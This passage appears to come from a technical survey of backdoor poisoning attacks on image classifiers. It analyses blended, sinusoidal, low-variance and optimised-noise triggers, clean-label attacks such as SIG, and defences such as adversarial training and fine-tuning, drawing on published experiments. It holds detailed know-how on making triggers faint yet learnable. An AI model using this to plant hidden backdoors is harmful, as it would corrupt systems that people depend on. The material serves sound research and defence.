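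Both effects also come out of a mathematical analysis by Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. They study a linear classifier with two classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of data points, when the number of pixels is comparable to the number of training images. The attacker adds a fixed pattern of strength s to some images of one class and changes their labels. For a classifier trained with squared loss, the weight that it ends up giving to the pattern is approximately

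w(s) = As / (B + Cs²)

where A, B and C are positive numbers that do not depend on s. The weight grows at first, peaks at s = √(B/C), and then shrinks. At twice the peak strength it is down to 80 percent of its maximum, and at five times to 38 percent. For the logistic loss, which is closer to what image classifiers use, the weight also peaks and then falls towards zero.

The attack's success depends on the test strength times w(s), minus the classifier's response to the real content of the image. That response grows with the training strength s, because strongly marked poisoned images interfere less with learning the true classes, so clean accuracy rises too. Because of the subtraction, weak training works better when the test trigger is weak, but stronger training can work better when the test trigger is strong. Chen's noise behaved this way at 0.1 and 0.5.

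C is proportional to the poisoned share of the training set, so in the theory the best training strength falls as the number of poisoned images rises, dropping by about half when the number quadruples. Chen and colleagues' results also fit this pattern. When they tested noise at 0.2, training at 0.2 worked better with 115 and 230 poisoned images, and training at 0.1 worked better with 577 and 1,154.

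The agreement is only qualitative, because DeepID is not linear, has 1,283 classes and learned a blended pattern rather than an added one. Flynn and colleagues also tested a deep network, a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5 percent of the images poisoned. Averaged over 25 runs, success again peaked and then declined as training strength rose, while clean accuracy increased. That trigger was a two-by-two-pixel patch in a corner, so the test does not directly show that the effect holds for a trigger spread over the whole image.

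### How small changes add up

A trigger can change each pixel by far less than that pixel naturally varies between photographs and still be easy to detect, because a network can combine evidence from thousands of pixels. A simple linear model, using assumed values rather than measurements, shows how much this helps.

Suppose the trigger moves each of d pixel values up or down by ε levels. The Euclidean length of the change is ε√d. A linear detector can multiply each pixel value by +1 or −1, to match the direction in which the trigger moves it, add up the results and divide by √d. The trigger raises this score by ε√d. On clean images the score also varies, with a standard deviation σ that depends on how much natural images differ from one another along this particular pattern. The trigger therefore stands out by

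ε√d / σ

standard deviations.

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.4, and a trigger that changes every value by ε = 4 levels has a length of about 222. In CIFAR-10, a single pixel value varies from photograph to photograph with a standard deviation of roughly 64 levels. A four-level change at one pixel is a sixteenth of that, which is almost no help to a detector. If all the pixels varied independently, σ would be 64 for every pattern, and the whole trigger would shift an image by about 3.5 standard deviations. A threshold set halfway between clean and triggered images would then misclassify about 4 percent of each.

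Pixels in a photograph do not vary independently, so the choice of pattern matters a great deal. Brightening every pixel by four levels is a very poor trigger. If the average brightness of photographs varies with a standard deviation of 30 levels, σ along this pattern is 30 × 55.4, or about 1,660, and the trigger stands out by only 0.13. Natural images vary much less along a fine pattern that moves neighbouring pixels in opposite directions. If σ were 20 along such a pattern, the same four-level change would stand out by 11. Ignoring clipping, the two triggers have the same largest pixel change, Euclidean distance and PSNR (36.1 dB), but the fine pattern is more than 80 times easier for this detector to find.

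A detector can also do better by looking for only part of the pattern. Suppose half of the trigger's squared length lies along a direction where images vary a lot (σ = 1,000) and half along one where they vary little (σ = 20). If the detector looks for the whole pattern, σ is about 707 and the trigger stands out by only 0.3 standard deviations. If it looks only for the half where images vary little, the trigger's length is 157 and σ is 20, so the trigger stands out by 7.8 standard deviations. A pattern can therefore be easy to learn even if most of it is lost among the natural differences between images.

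The model also suggests that weaker triggers need more poisoned images. Averaging n poisoned images and subtracting the average clean image leaves the pattern, ε levels at each pixel, plus random variation of about 64/√n levels. For ε = 4 the two are equal in size when n = 256, and halving ε would quadruple the number of images needed. Strength mattered less than this with Chen's noise trigger. With 115 poisoned images, a training strength of 0.1 and a test strength of 0.5, the attack succeeded 68.88 percent of the time. Doubling the number of images raised this to 96.74 percent, and doubling the training strength instead raised it to 97.43 percent. Doubling the strength therefore helped about as much as doubling the number of images, whereas under the model it would help as much as quadrupling it. Part of the gap may come from the fixed test strength, which penalises stronger training.

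### What statistical theory adds

The ratio of length to natural spread is also central to the more general theory of Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*. In their setup, the attacker adds a fixed pattern to a random share of the training inputs, relabels them all as the target class, and later adds the pattern at the same strength to test inputs. They call an attack successful if, as the training set grows, the poisoned model's errors on clean and on triggered inputs both shrink as fast as an unpoisoned model's errors on clean inputs.

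Their upper limit on those errors includes the probability that a clean image lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured along the trigger. If the data follow a bell curve, this probability depends only on the trigger's length divided by σ. In the example with ε = 4, a quarter of the length is about 55 levels, so the probability is about 39 percent if σ is 64 and 0.6 percent if σ is 20. A trigger of a given length therefore works best in the direction in which clean images vary least.

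The theory also gives a minimum length for the trigger, though not in brightness levels. For bell-shaped data, this minimum grows in proportion to √(ln n), where n is now the size of the whole training set. The error of a model trained on clean data shrinks as a power of n, and the overlap between clean and triggered images has to shrink equally fast. On a bell curve that overlap falls exponentially with the square of the length, so a small increase in length is enough. Going from 50,000 to 600,000 training images raises the required length by only 11 percent if the poisoned share stays the same. Wang and colleagues do not settle what happens when that share shrinks towards zero, although attacks with a few dozen poisoned images in a very large dataset are close to that case.

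Wang and colleagues prove that if clean images do not vary at all along some direction, a trigger in that direction succeeds however faint it is. They offer this as an explanation for invisible triggers, since images occupy only a small part of the space of all possible pixel grids. But photographs contain camera noise, and the smallest possible change in a stored image is one whole brightness level, so a direction with exactly zero variation is more likely in something like the black margin of a handwritten digit than in a photograph. The theorem also applies to models flexible enough to separate clean images from triggered ones, and a network with that flexibility may still not learn to separate them.

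Wang and colleagues find that a longer trigger is always better, while Flynn and colleagues find a peak, because Flynn and colleagues hold the test strength fixed and Wang and colleagues let it rise with the training strength. Chen's results with noise are consistent with both. With 1,154 images, raising both strengths from 0.1 to 0.2 increased success from 44.90 to 93.15 percent, while raising only the training strength reduced it to 14.17 percent.

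The experiments by Wang and colleagues support the claim about direction only weakly. In a simulation with two-dimensional data, triggered inputs had the fewest errors when the trigger pointed along the direction of least variance. That direction was also at right angles to the line between the two classes, so either property could explain the result. On CIFAR-10, image warping and two attacks designed to blur the difference between clean and poisoned images (Adaptive Patch and Adaptive Blend) changed low-variance dimensions more than an ordinary patch did, which Wang and colleagues took as confirmation that those attacks are more effective. But in a later comparison of ten attacks by Tajalli and colleagues, with 5 percent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the ordinary patch reached 100 percent success, warping 98.5 percent, and the two adaptive attacks only 30.1 and 53.9 percent.

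### Low-variance patterns in real networks

Truong and colleagues had already tried such directions with the low-variance pattern described earlier. This pattern contains only the last principal components of an outside picture, which are the patterns along which the training images vary least. Truong and colleagues compared the low-variance pattern with a sine wave and with a black square placed either at a fixed position or at random positions.

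Truong and colleagues replaced 10 percent of the target class with triggered images from other classes, which is 1 percent of the training set for CIFAR-10 and about 2 percent for Flowers, a set of photographs of five kinds of flower at 224 by 224 pixels. The networks had already learned from ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. The average success rates over all target classes, in percent, were:

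| Dataset | Network | Black square, fixed | Sine wave, α = 0.1 | Low-variance, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 74 | 90 | 55 |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet | 74 | 63 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet-Mobile | 67 | 79 | 16 |
| Flowers | ResNet-50 | 75 | 24 | 26 |
| Flowers | NasNet | 65 | 18 | 6 |
| Flowers | NasNet-Mobile | 33 | 14 | 12 |

The low-variance trigger was the least successful of the four patterns in every case but one, although under the linear model it should have an advantage. The sine wave did far better on CIFAR-10, even though it is very smooth and natural images vary a good deal along gentle gradients of this kind. One full wave takes 40 pixels, so a 32-pixel image contains only four fifths of one.

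The likely reason is the trigger's length. Most of a photograph's content lies in the main components, so a picture that keeps only the minor ones has very little contrast, and blending it in even at α = 0.5 may add only a short trigger. Truong and colleagues set both blend ratios by eye and did not match the triggers for length. Flynn and colleagues kept the length fixed and used principal components of CIFAR-10 as triggers for their ResNet-18. Success was highest along the components with the least variance, which directly supports the theory in a deep network, though only with two classes.

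The two results differ in how they limit the trigger. A low-variance direction is the best choice if the limit is on Euclidean length, but in the experiments of Truong and colleagues, a smooth wave was usually learned better when the limit was on what a person notices. Those experiments also started from networks that had already learned general visual features, which may be less responsive to faint, fine detail than networks trained from scratch.

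Other factors also affected the outcome in these experiments. When the same number of triggered images came from a single class instead of all the others, the success of the sine wave on CIFAR-10 fell from 97 to 58 percent for ResNet-50 and from 73 to 27 percent for NasNet. Truong and colleagues suggest that a network learns a pattern better when it appears on many kinds of object. The sine wave's lower figures on Flowers may also be due to the smaller number of poisoned images, which was between 67 and 98, compared with about 300 on CIFAR-10.

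In a further 432 runs with varying blend ratios, attack success increased with α and was highest when the pattern was clearly visible. Further training on clean images, a fifth as many as in the poisoned set, reduced the sine wave's success on CIFAR-10 to between 6 and 8 percent at α = 0.1, but it was not always effective when α was high. A model may therefore learn a faint trigger and then forget it if the owner continues training on clean data.

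Chen's two face-recognition networks provide a similar test of the linear model. Under that model, random noise should be an easier trigger than a smooth cartoon of the same length, because natural images vary less along the noise. For DeepID, however, the cartoon was the easier trigger. It reached 75.44 percent when trained at a strength of 0.05 and tested at 0.2 with 115 images. Noise reached only 53.74 percent when tested at 0.2, even though it was trained at a much greater strength, also 0.2.

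Chen and colleagues also tried VGG-Face, a network of 38 layers that had already learned from 2.6 million photographs of celebrities. They kept the first 37 layers frozen and trained only the last one on the poisoned data. The cartoon, at 0.05 in training and 0.2 at test, now needed 1,154 images to reach 92.70 percent, whereas DeepID had reached 95.70 percent with 230. Noise, at 0.2 and 0.5, needed only 11 images to reach 99.86 percent. (The noise was much stronger than the cartoon, so the hundredfold difference in images does not come from the type of pattern alone.)

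The linear model can account for this if its input is the output of the network's earlier layers rather than the pixels, which the theory of Wang and colleagues allows. The frozen layers of VGG-Face had learned to recognise people despite changes of lighting and background, so they may have removed much of the cartoon. The noise may have pushed their output in a direction along which ordinary faces hardly vary, where a single trainable layer could easily detect it. Nobody measured the spread along the cartoon's direction or the noise's, so this is a conjecture.

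Image size is another possible explanation. DeepID took pictures of 47 by 55 pixels, and VGG-Face took pictures of 224 by 224. If the noise was blended in before the pictures were shrunk, shrinking them would have weakened the noise by averaging neighbouring pixels, but would have had little effect on the cartoon's large shapes.

### How many images a blend needs today

The comparison by Tajalli and colleagues includes a blended picture that changes CIFAR-10 pixels by at most 49 levels, which corresponds to a blend ratio of about 0.2. The success rates below, in percent, are for a ResNet-18 with changed labels and include the ordinary patch for comparison.

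| Dataset | Blend, 0.3% poisoned | Blend, 5% poisoned | Patch, 0.3% poisoned | Patch, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.6 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 84.2 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 99.97 |
| Imagenette | 73.5 | 98.9 | 86.7 | 100 |

With 5 percent of the training images poisoned, the blend worked almost every time on all four datasets. At 0.3 percent it was less reliable than the patch on all of them, so covering the whole image did not make this trigger easier to learn from few examples. On CIFAR-10, where 0.3 percent is 150 images, the poisoned network's clean accuracy was 94.8 percent, against 94.7 percent for a network trained on unpoisoned data.

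The small number of poisoned images partly explains the low figure for Imagenette. In its usual form the dataset has about 9,500 training images, so 0.3 percent is only about 28. But the number of poisoned images isn't the only factor. Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 training images, and poisoning 300 of them gave a lower success rate than poisoning 150 did on CIFAR-10. Tiny-ImageNet also has 200 classes, and even the network trained without poisoned images classified only 59 percent of its clean test images correctly.

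Using a weaker blend in training than at test time makes the attack somewhat less reliable. Adaptive Blend, which uses this approach, had a success rate of 87.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and 54.4 percent on Imagenette at a poisoning rate of 0.3 percent. Raising the poisoning rate to 5 percent increased success on Imagenette to 94.9 percent but reduced it on CIFAR-10 to 53.9 percent. This drop can't be attributed to trigger strength alone, because the attack is also designed to make poisoned images resemble clean ones inside the network.

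### Training that penalises reliance on small changes

Adversarial training, which nearly disabled the blended cartoon in the experiments described earlier, is a different test of how easily a network learns a faint trigger. At each step, the trainer searches for the small distortion of each image that increases the loss most, and trains the network on the distorted image. A network that relies on faint patterns does badly in this training.

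Random distortions are much less effective. Gao and colleagues repeated the training with random noise of increasing strength added to the images:

| Distortion during training | Clean accuracy (%) | Success of the blended cartoon (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.50 | 98.47 |
| Worst-case, up to 4 levels | 87.17 | 4.56 |
| Random, standard deviation about 13 levels | 91.70 | 88.82 |
| Random, about 26 levels | 86.92 | 56.86 |
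| Random, about 38 levels | 83.28 | 23.38 |
| Random, about 51 levels | 79.38 | 12.53 |

With clean accuracy at about 87 percent in both cases, the cartoon still worked more than half the time after training with random noise, but hardly ever after adversarial training. In the linear model, small adversarial distortions can matter more than larger random ones because they all push the score the same way. Moving every pixel by four levels in the direction that best imitates or cancels a pattern can change the detector's score by up to 222. Random noise with a standard deviation of 26 levels changes it by only about 26, because the noise mostly cancels itself out.

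But the model does not explain why adversarial training removed the backdoor so completely. The blended picture that Tajalli and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 has a length of about 1,250 levels, more than five times what the distortion can cancel. If the cartoon used by Gao and colleagues was similarly strong, a detector that used the whole pattern could still have told triggered images from clean ones, but the network did not learn to do this. Clean accuracy also fell, so adversarial training probably suppressed faint detail that helps with ordinary classification as well.

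The limit on each pixel also explains why patches are more resistant. A patch can change a few pixels by 200 levels, so a distortion of four levels barely affects it. When Gao and colleagues added a patch to correctly labelled images, it still worked every time at a limit of 12 levels. It stopped working only at 16 levels, where clean accuracy had fallen to about 70 percent.

Gao and colleagues combined distortions of up to two levels with slight pixel shifts to cover both kinds of trigger. On CIFAR-10, this cut the attack's success rate to 3.74 percent for the cartoon and 5.48 percent for blended random noise, with clean accuracy at 82 and 81 percent. On CIFAR-100, the cartoon's success rate fell to 6.69 percent, but the noise still succeeded on 22.88 percent of images, even though clean accuracy had dropped from 76 to 57 percent.

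## Sinusoids and ramps added to correctly labelled images

The experiments above gave wrong labels to the images with blended triggers. In 2019, Barni and colleagues used clean-label poisoning, which keeps the labels correct. They added a simple brightness pattern to some training images of the target class. Later papers call the attack SIG, after its best-known trigger, a sinusoidal signal.

### The three signals, column by column

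The ramp adds jΔ/m to column j of an image with m columns, and the sinusoid adds Δ sin(2πjf/m). A third signal, the triangle, adds jΔ/m in the left half of the image and (m − j)Δ/m in the right half. In a colour image, each signal adds the same amount to the red, green and blue values.

On an image 32 pixels wide, with Δ = 20 and f = 6, the formulas give these values in brightness levels:

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
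|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoid | 18.5 | 14.1 | −7.7 | −20 | −7.7 | 14.1 | 18.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Triangle | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

After the sinusoid is added, a row of pixels that all had the value 100 begins 118, 114, 92, 80. Each wave is about 5.3 columns wide, so the columns fall at different points on successive waves. The amounts added to columns 9 to 16 are the same as those added to columns 1 to 8 but with the signs reversed, and the pattern repeats from column 17.

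The triangle peaks at Δ/2, half its stated amplitude, in the middle of the image. In the slides for their conference talk, Barni and colleagues swap its two halves, so the signal starts near Δ at the left edge, falls to Δ/2 in the middle and rises to Δ again at the right edge. That version adds three times as much brightness on average, so "a triangle with Δ = 30" could mean either of two quite different signals.

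### Why correct labels make the backdoor harder to plant

A network that already recognises the target class by its appearance gains little by also learning the trigger, but it gains much more when the labels are wrong. Under cross-entropy, the usual training loss, each image pushes up the score of its labelled class in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that class. Suppose the target class is the digit 4. If the network is 99 percent sure that a 4 with the ramp added is a 4, the image pushes with a strength of 0.01. If the attacker instead relabels a 7 with the ramp added as "4", and the network gives "4" a probability of 1 percent, the strength is 0.99, about a hundred times as large.

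These numbers are for a network that has nearly finished learning the digits. Early in training, p is low for every image, so correctly labelled images cause large weight updates too, and badly written 4s continue to do so for longer. A clean-label backdoor presumably gets most of its strength from early training and from badly written 4s.

The class poisoning rate largely determines whether the network learns to treat the signal as sufficient for the target class but not necessary. If the rate is too low, the training set contains too few marked images for the network to learn the signal. On digits, the attack's success dropped rapidly at rates below 0.2, though Barni and colleagues give no figures for that range.

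If the class poisoning rate is too high, the network learns that an image without the signal is not in the target class. With ten equally common digits and no poisoning, 10 percent of the images without a ramp are 4s. This share falls to 6.3 percent at a class poisoning rate of 0.4, 2.2 percent at 0.8, and zero at 1. At a rate of 1, the network can reduce its loss by treating a missing ramp as proof that the digit is not a 4, and it will then misread ordinary 4s. Turner and colleagues saw this failure when they poisoned a whole class.

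### Results on handwritten digits

Barni and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, which has about 6,000 training images of each digit. Without an attack it classified 99 percent of test digits correctly. They added a ramp with Δ = 30 to between 20 and 40 percent of the images of one digit, trained the network, and then added ramps of various strengths to test images of the other nine digits. These are the shares that the network assigned to the target digit, in percent:

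| Target digit | Class poisoning rate | Test Δ = 30 | Test Δ = 40 | Test Δ = 60 | Test Δ = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 77 | 83 | 91 | 93 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 71 | 79 | 88 | 92 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 85 | 91 | 96 | 97 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 23 | 27 | 34 | 44 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 67 | 75 | 86 | 90 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 69 | 77 | 88 | 92 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 28 | 35 | 45 | 55 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 49 | 61 | 77 | 87 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 70 | 77 | 86 | 90 |
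| 9 | 0.2 | 67 | 75 | 86 | 89 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 73 | 79 | 88 | 92 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 91 | 95 | 99 | 99 |

For the digit 4, the attack's success rate ranges from 23 to 92 percent. Raising only the test amplitude from 30 to 80 increases it from 23 to 44 percent, and raising only the class poisoning rate from 0.2 to 0.4 increases it from 23 to 69 percent. A stronger test trigger helps in every row, as it did with blended pictures, but it cannot compensate when the network has barely learned the signal.

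The choice of target digit matters as much as the number of poisoned images. At the same test amplitude, the attack worked on 77 percent of images with 1,200 poisoned 2s and 69 percent with 2,400 poisoned 4s. Barni and colleagues say the best form of signal should depend on the target class, but they used the same ramp for every target digit in this test. They do not explain why 4 and 7 were so much harder at the lowest rate. Chance probably plays a part, since success for the digit 2 fell from 77 to 71 percent when the rate rose from 0.2 to 0.3, which would be odd if the figures were averages over many trained networks.

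Accuracy on clean digits stayed above 97 percent in every case, compared with 99 percent without an attack. Barni and colleagues add that training with Δ = 40, which they still consider invisible, makes the attack more effective. The highest success rates in the table, however, come from a ramp with a test amplitude of 80. It raises the right-hand edge of a black background to almost a third of full brightness, which a person looking at the test image could hardly miss.

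### What correct labels cost in poisoned images

Barni and colleagues altered 20 to 40 percent of the images in one of ten classes, which is 2 to 4 percent of the whole training set. They compare the 20 to 40 percent with an earlier changed-label attack that succeeded with 1 to 4 percent, and conclude that their attack has to alter about ten times as many images. If the earlier figures are shares of the whole training set, the two attacks altered about the same number of images.

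Other results support the claim better. In the earlier changed-label experiments, 75 to 150 poisoned images out of 50,000 were enough for a patch or a blended picture to work on most CIFAR-10 test images. The ramp worked less well with 1,200 to 2,400 poisoned images, even though its dataset was much easier.

Peng, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack*, added the sinusoid to 4 percent of the MNIST training set and changed the labels. That is 2,400 images, the same number as at a class poisoning rate of 0.4. The attack succeeded every time, whereas the ramp with correct labels had succeeded on 69 to 91 percent of images when the training and test strengths were equal. The comparison is loose, since the signals and networks differ and Peng and colleagues used the most effective of four frequencies, but the result is consistent with the argument about the loss.

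Peng and colleagues found similar results on three other datasets, with success rates of 99.96 percent on CIFAR-10, 99.36 percent on German traffic signs and 99.87 percent on CelebA (celebrity photographs). So when a sinusoid works poorly with correct labels, the pattern is unlikely to be too hard for a network to detect.

Barni and colleagues also count it as an advantage of SIG that the attacker can choose at test time which classes to attack, because the poisoned images all come from the target class. SIG does allow this, but an attacker who changes labels has the same freedom if they put the trigger on training images from all the other classes.

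### Traffic signs, and the classes missing from the average

For a harder test, Barni and colleagues took the 16 largest classes of a German traffic-sign dataset, with about 1,000 training images each, and resized the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels. The network was LeNet-5, a small and old design, and it was about 98 percent accurate without an attack. They added the sinusoid with Δ = 20 and f = 6 to 20 percent of one class, or about 200 images. The results, in percent, were:

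| Target sign | Test Δ = 20 | Test Δ = 30 | Test Δ = 40 | Test Δ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 50 | 73 | 81 | 79 | 83 |
| Another speed limit | 39 | 62 | 76 | 87 |
| Prohibition sign | 52 | 71 | 83 | 93 |
| Danger sign | 26 | 48 | 60 | 78 |

Each of these attack success rates is an average over only the seven classes on which the attack worked best, out of the 15 that could have been attacked.

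The eight missing classes did no better than the worst of the seven, and some may have hardly responded at all. Assuming equally large classes, the average over all 15 is at most the published figure, and would be 7/15 of it if all eight had a success rate of zero. The full average is therefore between 12 and 26 percent for the danger sign at Δ = 20, and between 43 and 93 percent for the prohibition sign at Δ = 60. At a test amplitude of 20, where the attackers themselves judged the stripes almost invisible, the four published figures average 47.5 percent, so the full average is between 22 and 47.5 percent.

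The selection also favours signs that look like the target. When the target was the 50 sign, Barni and colleagues noticed that other speed limits were generally the easiest signs to attack. These five signs may well make up most of the seven classes in that row. Turning a 30 into a 50 requires a much smaller change than turning a triangular warning sign into a 50, and the averages do not show how often the attack worked on warning signs.

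A later experiment gives some idea of the full averages. In *UltraClean*, Zhao and Lao (2023) repeated the attack on traffic signs to test a method for filtering out poisoned images. They used a ResNet, a more modern type of network, and poisoned 30 percent of the target class with the same Δ = 20 and f = 6. They tried each class in turn as the target and published the ten with the highest success rates. Even with a test amplitude of 80, success on those ten ranged from 17 to 74 percent and averaged 55 percent. This average is within the range that the selection by Barni and colleagues leaves open, but far below the 78 to 93 percent they published for a test amplitude of 60. The average over all target classes would be lower still, because Zhao and Lao left out the less successful ones.

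Raising the class poisoning rate above 0.2 did little to improve the attack on traffic signs, though it helped with digits. Barni and colleagues conclude that the network learns the sinusoid, but in many cases changes its prediction only when the stripes are much stronger than in training. This fits the argument about correct labels. The stripes appeared on some 50 signs in training, but the network could identify those signs without them, so it gives the stripes too little weight to override the shape of a different sign.

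### Matching the signal to the pictures

Barni and colleagues chose the ramp for digits because MNIST images have a nearly uniform dark background. The rightmost columns of a clean image are almost always pure black. A ramp with Δ = 30 raises those pixels to nearly 30, so the background looks only slightly uneven to a person, but a single pixel near the right-hand edge is enough to distinguish most marked images from clean ones.

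The network may therefore not be learning a ramp. A detector that responds only to a margin slightly brighter than black would do just as well on these images, and the published tests cannot distinguish the two. Such a detector would also explain why larger test amplitudes helped in every row, since they make the same margin brighter.

The ramp failed on the traffic signs. Barni and colleagues expected it to be hard to detect in pictures with so much texture, and they say their tests confirmed this, but they do not publish the numbers. Photographs of signs have no region that is always black, and many are brighter on one side because of sunlight, shadow or the sky behind the sign. These differences can easily hide a gradient of 20 levels across the frame. In the linear model discussed earlier, natural images vary a great deal along the ramp.

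The sinusoid repeats every 5.3 columns, and few objects in a small photograph of a road sign have such narrow stripes across the entire frame. The pattern also suits LeNet-5, whose first-layer filters are five pixels wide. One filter covers almost a complete wave, over which the brightness changes by up to 40 levels, whereas a ramp with Δ = 20 changes by only 2.5 levels across the same five pixels. This explanation is a conjecture, since nobody inspected the filters, but it would account for both results.

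A signal that is easier for a classifier to detect is also easier for people to detect. Barni and colleagues considered the sinusoid less well hidden than the ramp and left the search for a better signal to future work. In their talk, they also listed the backdoor's dependence on the dataset as a topic for further study.

### Two backdoors in one network

An attacker with several signals could in principle choose which of several classes an image is assigned to. Barni and colleagues tried this on digits by adding the ramp to 40 percent of the 5s and the triangle to 40 percent of the 9s, with Δ = 30 in both training and testing. One passage in their paper gives different settings, but the figure caption and the slides both give these. The classifier labelled most images with the ramp as 5s and most images with the triangle as 9s, though it sometimes labelled images with the ramp as 9s.

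They suggest that the ramp and triangle signals may be too similar, and the formulas support this. The triangle is identical to the ramp in the left half of the image in the paper's version, and in the right half in the slides' version. Either way, the network can use only the other half to tell the two signals apart.

On traffic signs they gave the two backdoors different frequencies, with f = 6 for the 50 sign and f = 3 for the prohibition sign. They again trained with Δ = 20 and a class poisoning rate of 0.2, and averaged over the seven best classes:

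| Target sign | Alone, test Δ = 40 | With a second backdoor, test Δ = 40 | Alone, test Δ = 60 | With a second backdoor, test Δ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 50 (f = 6) | 79 | 80 | 83 | 90 |
| Prohibition sign (f = 6 alone, f = 3 with the other) | 83 | 56 | 93 | 67 |

The backdoor for the 50 sign was just as effective when it shared the network with another backdoor. The one for the prohibition sign did much worse, but its frequency had also changed. At f = 3 each wave is almost 11 columns wide, and bands this broad are closer to the gradual changes in light that made the ramp fail. The lower frequency is the likelier cause, because the 50 sign's backdoor should have weakened too if sharing the network were the main problem.

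### SIG in later experiments

SIG became a standard attack for testing defences, often with settings that Barni and colleagues never tried. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, used it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and "plane" as the target class. They added the sinusoid to 80 percent of the plane images, or about 8 percent of the whole training set. The 80 percent rate was twice the highest rate in the original digit tests and four times the rate used for the sign results. The attack succeeded on 94.26 percent of test images from other classes.

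In the same experiments, Wu and Wang blended random noise into 5 percent of the images from the other classes and changed their labels, and this attack succeeded every time. The correctly labelled sinusoid was weaker, even with well over a thousand more poisoned images.

The network with the SIG backdoor classified 93.64 percent of clean images correctly, slightly less than the other backdoored networks, which ranged from 93.73 to 94.82 percent. This suggests that a rate of 0.8 did not make the stripes necessary for recognising a plane, but the figure is an average over ten classes, and Wu and Wang do not give the accuracy for each class. If accuracy on planes alone fell by ten percentage points, the average would fall by only one.

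This backdoor was also easy to remove. When Wu and Wang continued training the network on 500 clean images, the success rate of SIG fell from 94.26 to 0.40 percent, while blended noise still worked on 47 percent of images. With 50 clean images, SIG fell to 12.6 percent and blended noise stayed at 100 percent. Correct labels cannot fully explain why SIG was so easy to remove, even if they meant that the network never needed the stripes. After training on the 500 images, a clean-label patch still worked on 12.5 percent of images, while a changed-label trigger that varies from picture to picture worked on only 1 percent.

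Whether SIG is still hard to see in such experiments depends on the amplitude, which papers do not always state clearly. Wu and Wang say only that they follow Barni and colleagues, who used several. Peng and colleagues give Δ = 0.05 without a scale. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this is about 13 levels, fainter than the original 20, yet they describe the trigger as less stealthy than image warping. (One of their four frequencies is f = 16. On an image 32 pixels wide, the formula then gives zero in every column, so taken literally that trigger changes nothing.)

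Zhao and Lao do state both amplitudes. They added the original sinusoid to training images with Δ = 20 but measured success with Δ = 80. At Δ = 80, the brightest and darkest stripes differ by up to 160 levels and the PSNR is only about 13 dB, ignoring clipping. Stripes that strong would be obvious to anyone who looked at the test image, yet the attack still failed on nearly half the images on average.

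## Faint noise patterns, arbitrary and optimised

Arbitrary and optimised noise triggers can look alike but work for different reasons. A network trained on clean data does not associate an arbitrary pattern, such as the random noise that Chen and colleagues blended into faces, with any class. The pattern becomes a trigger only because the poisoned images link it to the target class. An attacker makes an optimised pattern by adjusting the noise on a substitute network until it moves images towards the target class even before any poisoning. Poisoning then strengthens a response that the victim's network would partly have had without it.

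One can distinguish an arbitrary pattern from an optimised one by adding it to images from other classes and counting how often a network trained on clean data assigns them to the target class. An arbitrary pattern should hardly change the count, while an optimised pattern can raise it a little or a great deal, depending on its strength.

### One pattern that moves many images

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Most methods compute a new alteration for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found single small patterns that make an unpoisoned network misclassify most natural images, and the same patterns often worked on other networks too. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines such a pattern by two conditions: its size stays below a set limit, and it changes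 the predicted class of at least a set share of images. A second survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), reports that patterns with at most 4 percent of the image's magnitude changed the prediction for about 80 percent of images or more. Measured by the largest pixel change, 4 percent is about 10 brightness levels.

Those patterns produce any wrong answer, whereas a backdoor attacker wants a particular one. Let f be the substitute network, t the target class and L the loss. The attacker looks for the pattern δ that makes

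the average of L(f(x + δ), t) over many images x

as small as possible, while no pixel value changes by more than ε. The loss is small when the network confidently assigns x + δ to class t. Because one δ has to serve all the images, a detail that helps with one truck and hurts with ten others does not lower the average. The solution consists of details that the network associates with t almost regardless of what else is in the picture.

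### Two masks on traffic signs

*Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation* (Liao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) compares an arbitrary pattern with an optimised one. The arbitrary pattern, a static mask, brightens the same pixel by a fixed amount in every small square of the picture, with squares of two by two pixels in the paper's example. The optimised pattern, an adaptive mask, starts at zero and is built up over repeated passes through images of one class, such as "no entry" signs. Whenever a substitute network does not yet assign an image to the target class, the method adds to the mask the smallest change that would bring the image to the boundary of that class, then cuts back any value over the limit. The finished mask does not have to move images into the target class by itself, because the attacker also poisons the training data with masked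 images whose labels have been changed.

Both masks had a limit of 10 levels in the main experiments, but the adaptive mask can be less faint than the static one. The static mask changes a quarter of the pixels, which gives a PSNR of about 34 dB. The adaptive mask can change every pixel by the full 10 levels, which would give about 28 dB.

Liao and colleagues considered attackers who know both the training data and the network, only the data, only the network, or neither. An attacker who lacks the data or the network uses a substitute, such as a separate collection of similar images or a network trained on them. Some attacks put the poisoned images in the training set from the start, and others added them while the owner was updating an existing network.

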